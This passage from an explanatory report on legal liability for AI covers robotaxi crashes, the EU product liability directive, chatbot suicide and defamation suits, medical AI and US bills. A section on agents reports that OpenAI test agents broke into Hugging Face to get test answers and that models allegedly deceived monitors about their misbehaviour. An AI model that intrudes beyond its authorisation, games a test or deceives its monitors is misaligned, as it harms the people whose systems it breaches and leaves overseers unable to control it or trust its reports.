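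The driver of an ordinary German car is also liable, and the law presumes the driver was at fault. A driverless car instead has a technical supervisor, who watches from outside and can switch the system off. The supervisor is liable only if the victim proves a careless breach of duty. Without a driver, the victim therefore loses one easy claim but can still claim against the keeper.

German law limits what a keeper owes without fault. For deaths and injuries in a single event, the limit is €5 million for ordinary driving and €10 million for automated driving, shared among all the victims. Anyone who can prove carelessness may claim more under ordinary tort law. The keeper rule has also exempted very slow vehicles, so victims of e-scooter riders have had to prove fault. *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern* (Hausding, 2026) describes a government bill to extend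 the rule to e-scooters. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, was due to vote on the bill in July.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an approved car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victims, including the person behind the wheel. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Any dispute about the software is therefore between an insurer and a carmaker, who can both afford experts. If the insurer can't prove its case, it bears the cost, which eventually goes into premiums.

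Under the British scheme, the insurer pays less if the victim was careless. It pays nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident was entirely caused by their negligence in letting the car drive itself when it shouldn't have. A policy can also exclude an insured person who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, but an injured pedestrian can generally still claim. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which regulates the companies, kept this compensation system.

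### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies put on the market or first use commercially after December 8, 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from December 9.) The old rules will still govern a robotaxi that entered service in November 2026.

| Article | Rule |
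|---|---|
| 4 | Software is a product, and a company that builds a product for its own use is a manufacturer |
| 6 | Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data |
| 7 | A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires |
| 9 | Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence |
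| 10 | Courts presume a defect in certain cases, and the company may try to disprove it |
| 11 | The company escapes liability if, for example, scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect |
| 13 | A third party's fault does not reduce what the company owes the victim, but the victim's own fault can |
| 15 | Neither a contract nor national law can limit the company's liability to the victim |

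Article 4 matters for companies like Waymo, which build or assemble a driving system and run it themselves without selling cars. Article 11 also stops a company from arguing that the software was sound when the car entered service if the defect came from a later update, or a missing safety update, within the company's control.

In the left-turn crash, the family would still have to prove a defect, but Article 10 could help them. A court has to presume a defect if the victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm, that the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that the company failed to disclose relevant evidence it had to produce. When a case is too technical for the victim to prove in full, showing that a defect was likely can be enough. Running over a man at a crosswalk looks like an obvious malfunction, so the company would probably have to prove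 that its software was not defective. The family of the man between the vans would have a harder time because nothing obviously broke, though they could argue that people are entitled to expect a taxi to act on what its sensors detect.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla owed only its third of the compensation. Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer whose defective product helped cause a crash owes the whole amount and can then try to recover some of it from the driver. But European courts seldom award punitive damages, which made up most of the Miami verdict, and their awards for pain and suffering are usually much lower than American ones.

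The directive leaves some choices to national governments, including whether a company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will keep refusing this defence, while Germany retains it except for genetically engineered products. The defence could matter a great deal for software that learns, because a company might argue that no known test would have revealed how its system would behave in a rare situation. But the defence depends on the general state of knowledge, not on what the company knew, and companies often test only part of what science makes possible.

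Each of the 27 member states has to pass its own law by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany has since passed its law, which applies from December 9 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The new German law has no ceiling on liability, according to the German chambers of commerce (DIHK, *Product liability extended*), whereas the old one capped a manufacturer's total payments for injuries from the same defect at €85 million. As of December 4, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

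A directive binds governments directly but private companies only through national law. An Austrian hurt by a defective robotaxi in January might therefore have to sue under the old rules, although courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Victims can sometimes claim compensation from a state that misses the deadline for putting a directive into national law.

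### The directive that Europe dropped

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify European law. The directive would have helped people who had to prove fault, mainly by letting courts presume that a company's carelessness had led to what its AI did. It would not have introduced strict liability.

Claims outside the product directive therefore still depend on national law, which often requires proof of fault. The largest group of these claimants is people who lose only money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money.

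Testing is another gap, because a company is not liable under the directive if it never put the product on the market or into service. Uber could have made this argument about the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, but it would probably have failed, because putting a product into service includes any first use in the course of a commercial activity. It is less clear whether a company would be liable for harm caused by an AI system still inside a laboratory.

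In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," she said (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mostly regulates how companies build and sell AI and does not give injured people a right to compensation, so her reply works better as an argument against more regulation than as an answer to who should pay victims.

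### Proposals for the United States

In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), the law professor David Vladeck thought that ordinary product liability could handle most crashes of driverless cars. He proposed strict liability for crashes that nobody could explain. He argued that victims deserve compensation, companies can spread the cost through prices, everyone saves on litigation, and a predictable rule may encourage innovation more than an unpredictable one. The companies that built the car could share the liability as a common enterprise, so the victim wouldn't have to work out whose part had failed.

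Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin went further in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). Under their proposal, "manufacturer enterprise responsibility", makers of highly automated vehicles would pay into a fund that compensated people for injuries arising from the vehicles' operation. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and the fund would replace injury lawsuits, much as workers' compensation replaced employees' suits against employers. The scheme would start only once such vehicles made up about a quarter of those on the road, so it would not cover people hurt by today's robotaxis.

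In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the economist Steven Shavell cared more about incentives than compensation. He considered a future in which most crashes involve two automated cars. Suppose such a crash causes $200,000 of harm, and either side could have prevented it by spending $150,000 on better software. If the two sides split the loss, neither will spend $150,000 to save $100,000. Shavell would make each side pay the full $200,000, and since that adds up to twice the harm, the money would go to the state. Victims would rely on their own insurance.

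This scheme solves the incentive problem, but it does not compensate a pedestrian who has no insurance. A government could use the money to compensate victims, although this would bring back some of the claims process that the scheme avoids.

Another law professor, Matthew Wansley, would make companies strictly liable for crashes involving their automated vehicles, whoever was at fault. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites Wansley and Vladeck among the scholars who favour strict liability. It calls strict liability "a viable path" when AI injures people, but does not argue for it over the alternatives, which include leaving the law alone. The article mainly opposes new statutes written for particular technologies.

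Dickinson also suggests that private insurance protects people more efficiently when nobody was at fault. Health insurance would pay a hospital faster than a lawsuit would. But many victims have too little insurance, and an insurer's payment for a broken leg gives the taxi company no reason to prevent the next injury unless the insurer recovers the money from the company.

### Why charge the safer driver more?

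Abbott's complaint that the law penalises machines that are safer than people is stronger against a rule that makes a company pay for every injury. If such a rule made driverless rides too expensive, some passengers would go back to human drivers and more people would get hurt.

The complaint is strongest in the United States, where human drivers rarely pay for the full harm they do. In Germany, the keeper of an ordinary car is already liable without fault, so a robotaxi company gets the same treatment as its competitors, apart from a higher cap on liability. An American state worried about the imbalance could make human drivers' insurers pay more often, as Germany does, instead of making companies pay less. That would raise premiums and be hard to pass.

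A company also saves money by crashing less, which weakens the complaint. In the Insurance Institute's study, human drivers had about five times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars. If human drivers are to blame for about half of theirs, Waymo could pay for every injury crash it was involved in, including those entirely someone else's fault, and still pay for fewer than half as many per mile as human drivers do, though each payment might be much larger.

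### What counts as caused by the car

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but someone still has to decide which car caused the crash. Suppose a speeding driver runs a red light and hits a robotaxi crossing on green. The driver injures his neck, and the robotaxi's passenger is also hurt.

Under Wansley's approach, the company pays for the crash even though its car was not at fault. The reasoning is that a company can often design its cars to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes, and will work harder at this if it has to pay for those crashes. The approach is less attractive if the company must also compensate the speeding driver, whose payment most existing rules would reduce or deny.

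German law treats the passenger's claim separately from the claims between the keepers of the two vehicles. The passenger can claim from either keeper, and neither can avoid paying by blaming the other car. The keepers then divide the cost according to how much each vehicle contributed to the crash. A keeper can avoid paying any share by showing that the crash was unavoidable even for an ideal driver, but a crash caused by a failure of the vehicle's own equipment never counts as unavoidable. When a computer is driving, it is unclear whether the ideal driver is a perfect human or a perfect machine. If courts chose the machine, the company would have to pay part of the cost much more often.

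The British Act covers accidents that an automated car only partly caused, which helps the passenger. The Act would be harder to apply to the Dallas death in August 2026, when another car threw a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A court might decide that the Waymo merely happened to be there, as the Texas Supreme Court decided about the truck in *Werner*.

### Can insurers bear it?

Insurers can easily cover frequent, independent losses, even when nobody is at fault, because they can predict the total. German insurers have done this for ordinary cars for generations. A robotaxi fleet's losses may not be independent, because one faulty update could make thousands of cars crash in the same week. Insurers would also find it hard to set a premium for a new company, which may have driven only a few million miles.

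Caps on payments make such risks easier to insure, and large companies can cover some losses themselves, but small companies may go bankrupt. The EU directive allows but does not require governments to run compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. It also requires the Commission to review the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030, which suggests that lawmakers were unsure about the insurance market.

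### Is a strict rule with a cap harsher than negligence?

A cap makes a strict rule harsher for small injuries and milder for large ones. Suppose the victim's loss is L, the cap is C, and a company facing negligence suits expects to pay a fraction q of each loss, because some victims lose and others never sue. The strict rule costs the company more when

the smaller of L and C > q × L

If the strict rule has a cap of $250,000 and q is one half, a company whose product causes a broken wrist with $60,000 in damages pays $60,000 under the strict rule and an average of $30,000 under negligence. For a death with $1 million in damages, it pays $250,000 under the strict rule and an average of $500,000 under negligence. For a brain injury that needs $10 million of lifelong care, it pays $250,000 and an average of $5 million. A low cap would therefore give companies leniency like that which careless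 drivers now get from their small insurance policies, and the leniency would be greatest for the worst harms.

Germany's cap is far higher. With the same value of q, an automated car's keeper would pay less under the strict rule only when a single event caused more than €20 million of harm. Even then the keeper might not save anything, because victims who can prove carelessness may sue for the rest. A cap reliably protects a company only when the strict claim is the victim's sole remedy, so companies are likely to ask for that in any American bill.

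Under a negligence rule, companies also risk punitive damages like those in Miami. A company might accept strict liability with a moderate cap on damages to avoid that risk and a public trial about its engineers' decisions. Victims would be paid sooner and more often, but evidence that would come out at trial, such as the crash data in *Benavides*, might never become public.

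## How are courts treating AI that does not drive?

As with driverless taxis, courts have to decide whether to judge chatbots, AI agents and medical software like careless people or like defective products. Most American plaintiffs argue both. Chatbots add a complication because their output is words, and American law protects speakers far more than it protects drivers.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

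In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's website chatbot said customers could claim the cheaper bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The page it linked to gave the airline's actual rule, which did not allow claims after the trip. Air Canada refused a refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims.

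In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement on which somebody reasonably relies. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives, including its chatbot, told customers. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of its website against another.

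Rivers treated the chatbot's answer much like a wrong answer from a clerk at the ticket desk. Moffatt did not need an expert to explain the software, which mattered because the award was only 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Because Rivers did not say what checks would have been enough, the ruling comes close to making the airline pay for every wrong answer that a customer reasonably believes, though it does not bind other courts.

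An American judge took a different approach a year later. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers gun rights, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It produced a false account in which Mark Walters, a radio host with no connection to the case, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Riehl soon discovered the error and never published the account. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

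In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had suffered no loss, and that he had no evidence of negligence. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system it knew could invent facts, but Cason replied that holding the company liable for that would amount to strict liability. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them, and Walters could not show what a reasonable company would have done differently.

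Rivers judged the statement itself, while Cason judged the company's efforts to prevent false statements. If other courts copy Cason, AI companies will get a form of leniency that careless drivers don't have, because a driver who hits someone cannot win by showing that she worked hard on her driving. The rulings also differ partly because Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money, while Riehl did neither. Defamation is also a special case, because the Supreme Court has since 1974 barred states from imposing liability without fault for false statements on matters of public concern.

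### Is a chatbot app a product?

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots playing fictional characters, celebrities or professionals. He became withdrawn, and his parents took him to a therapist who did not know about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

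In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the companies asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard. At that stage a judge assumes the complaint is true and decides only whether the law would allow the claims. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed.

The companies argued that the app was a service, so product liability did not apply. Florida's law does not define a product but gives examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products, and have rejected suits claiming that a video game's story inspired a killing. But in 2022 a Florida trial judge treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product, in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver the app had allegedly distracted.

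Conway divided Garcia's complaint along the same line. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, its human mannerisms and the lack of a way to block indecent content, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. The division is hard to apply because Setzer's alleged injury came through the conversations. Conway reasoned that the alleged design defects made those conversations possible, and that they could not have happened otherwise. A lawyer could argue the same about almost any harmful sentence by claiming that a better design would have filtered it out.

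Conway also allowed the negligence claim. In Florida, a defendant generally has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has custody of the person, as a hospital may. But Conway found a duty because the company had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and was in a position to control it. She said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the companies free to raise the First Amendment again later. She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

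No higher court reviewed the order. In January 2026 Garcia settled with the company, its founders and Google, who also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. The order is therefore one trial judge's reading of Florida law, and no jury decided whether the design was defective. The law professor Eric Goldman, who is sceptical of these suits, predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the order would encourage lawyers to file more of them.

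### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. They are suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They say OpenAI had technology to cut off requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If they can prove this, it would be good evidence of a reasonable alternative design, since OpenAI had already built the technology.

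*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI responded by arguing that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT caused his death. Tesla made a similar argument about George McGee pressing the accelerator. Causation will probably be harder to prove in these cases than in a car crash, because suicide usually has more than one cause and courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link to anyone else's carelessness. The families will argue that the link holds when the company could foresee the danger.

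In February 2026 a judge combined Raine with eleven other cases from around California in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original request concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Four of the eight include a claim of negligence per se, the doctrine that would help the Brooklyn pedestrian's family use the phone ban. The plaintiffs' request cites California's laws on involuntary manslaughter and assisting a suicide, presumably the laws they say ChatGPT broke.

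By July, OpenAI faced about two dozen suits over harm attributed to ChatGPT, with Microsoft also a defendant, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), so trials may be a long way off.

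Some of the victims never used ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state suit concerns her death and a federal suit concerns his. In April a federal judge refused to pause the federal suit until the state courts had finished, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Jurors may find Adams's case easier to accept than her son's because her position resembles that of Naibel Benavides Leon, who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot.

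A widow is also suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The company has also invoked the First Amendment, which the widow says does not protect it (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). People usually have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, though therapists in many states do when a patient threatens a particular person.

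State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, alleging negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive practices in one complaint that also names the chief executive, Sam Altman (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). Eight more states sued on October 14, mainly over claims that ChatGPT was safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that nine state courts will now consider many of the same legal claims in parallel, and they may well disagree.

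The plaintiffs may be able to win without settling whether a chatbot is a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. The state's courts are still divided over whether product liability covers such features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues that it should.

### Agents that broke into another company

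In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets and seemed to be trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

A person who did this would risk prosecution under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. But nobody has suggested that OpenAI's staff intended the break-in. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a civil suit instead in November. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

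The suit rests on two theories, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27. The second theory is public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither theory treats the agents as careless people or defective products. Neither requires Bonta to find an injured person, which makes the suit more like the California DMV's order against Waymo than a crash victim's claim.

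The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, and could be far larger if the judge counted every misled customer. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works. For a company of this size, those orders would probably matter more than the penalty.

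OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pointing to other labs would be only a partial defence in a negligence case. Learned Hand, the judge in the barge case, considered a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

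### Who pays when medical software is wrong

Medicine is the main exception to Hand's rule. American courts have traditionally judged doctors by what competent doctors customarily do, so a doctor who follows the profession's habits has usually not been found negligent, even if the habits are poor. Motorists have never had this defence, so a jury may find a driver careless for looking at a phone even though it is common.

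The law professors Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out what this means for AI in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 100 milligrams and a doctor consults AI software about a patient. In each row of this table, the patient gets the wrong dose and is harmed.

| Software recommends | Patient needed | Doctor gives | Is the doctor liable? |
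|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 200 mg | 100 mg | Probably not |
| 200 mg | 200 mg | 100 mg | Probably not |
| 200 mg | 100 mg | 200 mg | Probably |
| 100 mg | 100 mg | 200 mg | Probably |

The doctor's liability depends on whether she gave the usual dose, not on whether the software was right. Her safest course is therefore to use the software only to confirm what she would have done anyway. The patient in the second row then gets no benefit from the software, even though it was correct, and no compensation.

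This could change. Some states ask what a reasonable doctor would do instead of what doctors usually do, and in 2024 the American Law Institute moved its summary of the law in that direction. Under that standard, a doctor could be at fault for ignoring reliable software even if most of her colleagues ignored it too.

Jurors may already think this way. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults cases like those in the table. Doctors faced less blame if they accepted advice to give the usual treatment than if they rejected it. Rejecting advice to give an unusual treatment did not similarly reduce blame. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When software had flagged the bleed, 73% sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the software had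 missed it too. So overruling software can count against a doctor, while agreeing with it is only a modest excuse.

In practice, the doctor's insurer or the hospital is most likely to pay. Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) explains why this fits badly with negligence law. Negligence depends on what a person could have foreseen, and people who use AI often cannot tell when or why it will go wrong. Many systems find patterns that no human could check, and a doctor who has to second-guess each output gains little from the software. Busy people also stop watching a system closely when it is usually right. If courts excuse doctors for these reasons, patients injured by the software will go uncompensated. Selbst doubted that negligence law could fix this by itself and thought regulation would have to supply some of the missing information.

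*Who Is Liable When AI Kills?*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, gives the example of software that misses a swollen optic nerve, which an emergency doctor could not easily diagnose without a specialist. It criticizes liability inquiries for often stopping at the doctor or driver. It proposes having insurers test AI systems before covering them, special courts hear some cases, and federal standards replace some liability.

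The patient could sue the software's maker, but would have to show that the software is a product with a defect, and the maker will argue that the doctor was supposed to check it. Federal review seldom protects the maker, because most medical AI reaches the market through a quicker clearance that generally leaves state lawsuits possible. Full federal approval blocks most of those lawsuits.

No doctor shares the blame when patients consult a chatbot directly. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive and was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy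 Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If a court judged the chatbot as a doctor, OpenAI could ask to be held to the customary standard too. That would probably not help, since doctors don't customarily change a stranger's epilepsy drugs without an examination.

### Agents without intentions

Two proposals try to cover AI in general. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out that much of the law depends on what a person meant or knew. A public figure who sues for defamation, for instance, must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. If software has no intentions, a company could escape these rules by letting software do what its employees may not. Ayres and Balkin would judge AI by objective standards, such as reasonable care, or presume that it intends the ordinary consequences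 of its actions. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the software would be responsible for it, much as an employer is for its staff.

This would stop a company from blaming its software, as Air Canada seemed to do, but it does not settle whether a court should apply the objective standard to the output or to the company's precautions. Ayres and Balkin would mostly ask whether the company took reasonable steps to reduce the risk of defamation, which is close to the test OpenAI passed in *Walters*. Their premise is also less secure now. Bonta's complaint says OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". His legal claims still rest on what the company did, as Ayres and Balkin would recommend.

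Gabriel Weil is more concerned with disasters too large for any company to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, and impose strict liability. He would also allow punitive damages for smaller accidents that nearly became disasters, without proof of malice or recklessness.

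Suppose a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and its developer could pay at most $10 billion. The expected harm that nobody could collect is

($1 trillion − $10 billion) ÷ 10,000 = $99 million

If the same system also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a minor accident that exposes the danger, a court would add $990 million in punitive damages after that accident. The developer then faces the full expected cost in advance, while it can still pay.

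Weil's proposal has several problems. The award depends on the estimated chance of disaster, and nobody can measure a 1-in-10,000 chance of something unprecedented. If the minor accident cost its victim $1 million, the punitive award would be 990 times the compensation, while the Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times will be constitutional. Weil could reply that the Court has also let juries consider the harm that could have happened. A court might also find AI too common to be treated like blasting, since OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. However, only a few companies train the most advanced systems.

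Dickinson opposes special rules for AI because lawmakers cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology, large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves, and ordinary law already covers fraud and injury. These are better arguments against new statutes than against Weil's strict liability, which judges could adopt by extending an existing doctrine, though the punitive damages he proposes would probably need a statute.

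### Bills that would change who pays

The European Union's new directive makes software a product by law. American legislators are considering rules that pull in opposite directions.

| Measure | What it does | Effect on leniency toward companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate, 2025 | Makes AI systems products under federal law and lets victims and states sue over defective design and inadequate warnings | Less |
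| RISE Act, US Senate, 2025 | Protects developers from suits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if they publish how it works and its limits, unless they were reckless | More |
| California Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026 | Stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Less |
| Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, introduced in 2025 | Makes developers of the largest models strictly liable to non-users for conduct that would be wrongful in a person | Less |
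| Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026 | Protects developers of the largest models from liability for disasters if they publish safety reports and were not reckless | More |

The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle the dispute in *Garcia* for the whole country. It would help Garcia and the Raines more than someone like Moffatt, who can win a small claim without proving how the software failed. Garcia and the Raines would still have to prove a defect and causation.

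Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would increase leniency most in medicine. A doctor who gives the usual treatment on AI software's advice is probably not liable, and the bill would also protect the software's developer from liability, so the patient could be left with nobody to sue. Supporters can argue that professionals are best placed to catch errors and that the bill would make developers disclose more, but Selbst argues that professionals often can't catch them. Florida's failed Senate Bill 1616 would have given similar protection to makers of driving systems.

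Rhode Island's bill comes close to applying Koopman and Widen's "computer driver" idea to AI in general, because liability would depend on whether the conduct would be wrongful in a person, whatever care the developer took. Illinois's bill does nearly the opposite of what Weil proposes. It would remove liability for the disasters he worries about, those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Both U.S. senators' bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

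Congress could also override the states. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot cancel a state's injury law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many state AI laws and to stop states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. The Florida State University suit, a private claim, might survive such a rule if "penalising" does not include damages. Ordinary negligence and product liability law would probably survive a ban that covered only laws written for AI, but not one that covered every law that courts apply to AI.

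## How does each rule change what companies deploy and spend on safety?

A company that has to pay more for the injuries it causes may make its systems safer, deploy fewer of them, or do both. Economists treat these as separate decisions, which Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, called the level of care and the level of activity. For a motorist, care includes watching the road, and activity is how many miles she drives.

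### Care and activity

Suppose a taxi company can choose between three versions of its driving software. All the figures are invented and in cents per mile.

| Software | Cost of the software | Harm to pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Better | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Best | 7 | 6 | 13 |

Society should want the better version because it has the lowest total of safety spending and harm. The best version costs four cents more than the better one and prevents only two cents more harm.

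Under a negligence rule, a court using the Hand formula would expect the company to use the better version. If the company uses the basic one, it pays for the 14 cents of harm. If it uses the better one, it spends three cents and owes nothing for the remaining eight cents of harm, because it took reasonable care. Under strict liability it pays for all the harm as well as any precautions, so the three versions cost it 14, 11 and 13 cents, and it picks the better version under this rule too.

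People take more rides under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability the fare has to cover all 11 cents, but under negligence it covers only the three cents for software. Someone willing to pay five cents a mile more than the other costs of the trip will take the ride under negligence, although it costs society 11 cents. In Shavell's taxi example, drivers who take due care have no liability costs under negligence, so their fares are too low, and they carry too many passengers and hit too many pedestrians.

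Strict liability has the opposite weakness. If the company compensates every careful pedestrian it injures, pedestrians have a reason to be careful but no reason to walk less in dangerous places. Shavell proved that no rule based on the two sides' care and the harm done can get both activity levels right, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Lawmakers have to choose which activity to discourage, and few people want them to discourage walking.

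Now suppose the company pays for only 30% of the harm it does, whether or not it was careful, because many victims never sue or collect too little. The basic software then costs it 4.2 cents a mile, the better version 5.4 and the best 8.8. The company buys the basic version, and its fares cover only 30% of the harm.

### A robotaxi and the driver it replaces

In another hypothetical example, human driving causes 20 cents of harm a mile, and drivers pay 30% of it, or six cents, through their insurers. A robotaxi with the better software causes eight cents a mile.

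If the robotaxi company must pay in full for the harm it causes, it pays eight cents a mile, two cents more than the far more dangerous driver it replaces. To pay less than the driver, it must cut harm by more than 70%. In general, a company that pays in full pays less than human drivers only if it removes a larger share of the harm than the share they leave unpaid. This example puts numbers on Abbott's complaint about the law and automation.

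If the company inherits the drivers' 30% rate, it pays only 2.4 cents a mile and has less reason to improve safety. Suppose its fleet drives 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, and a $1 million repair would remove one cent of harm a mile. The repair would prevent $2 million of harm a year but save the company only 0.3 cents a mile, or $600,000 a year. If the repair lasted only a year, the company would lose money on it.

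| Rule | Robotaxi pays | Human driver pays | Robotaxi's advantage | Company saves by removing one more cent of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
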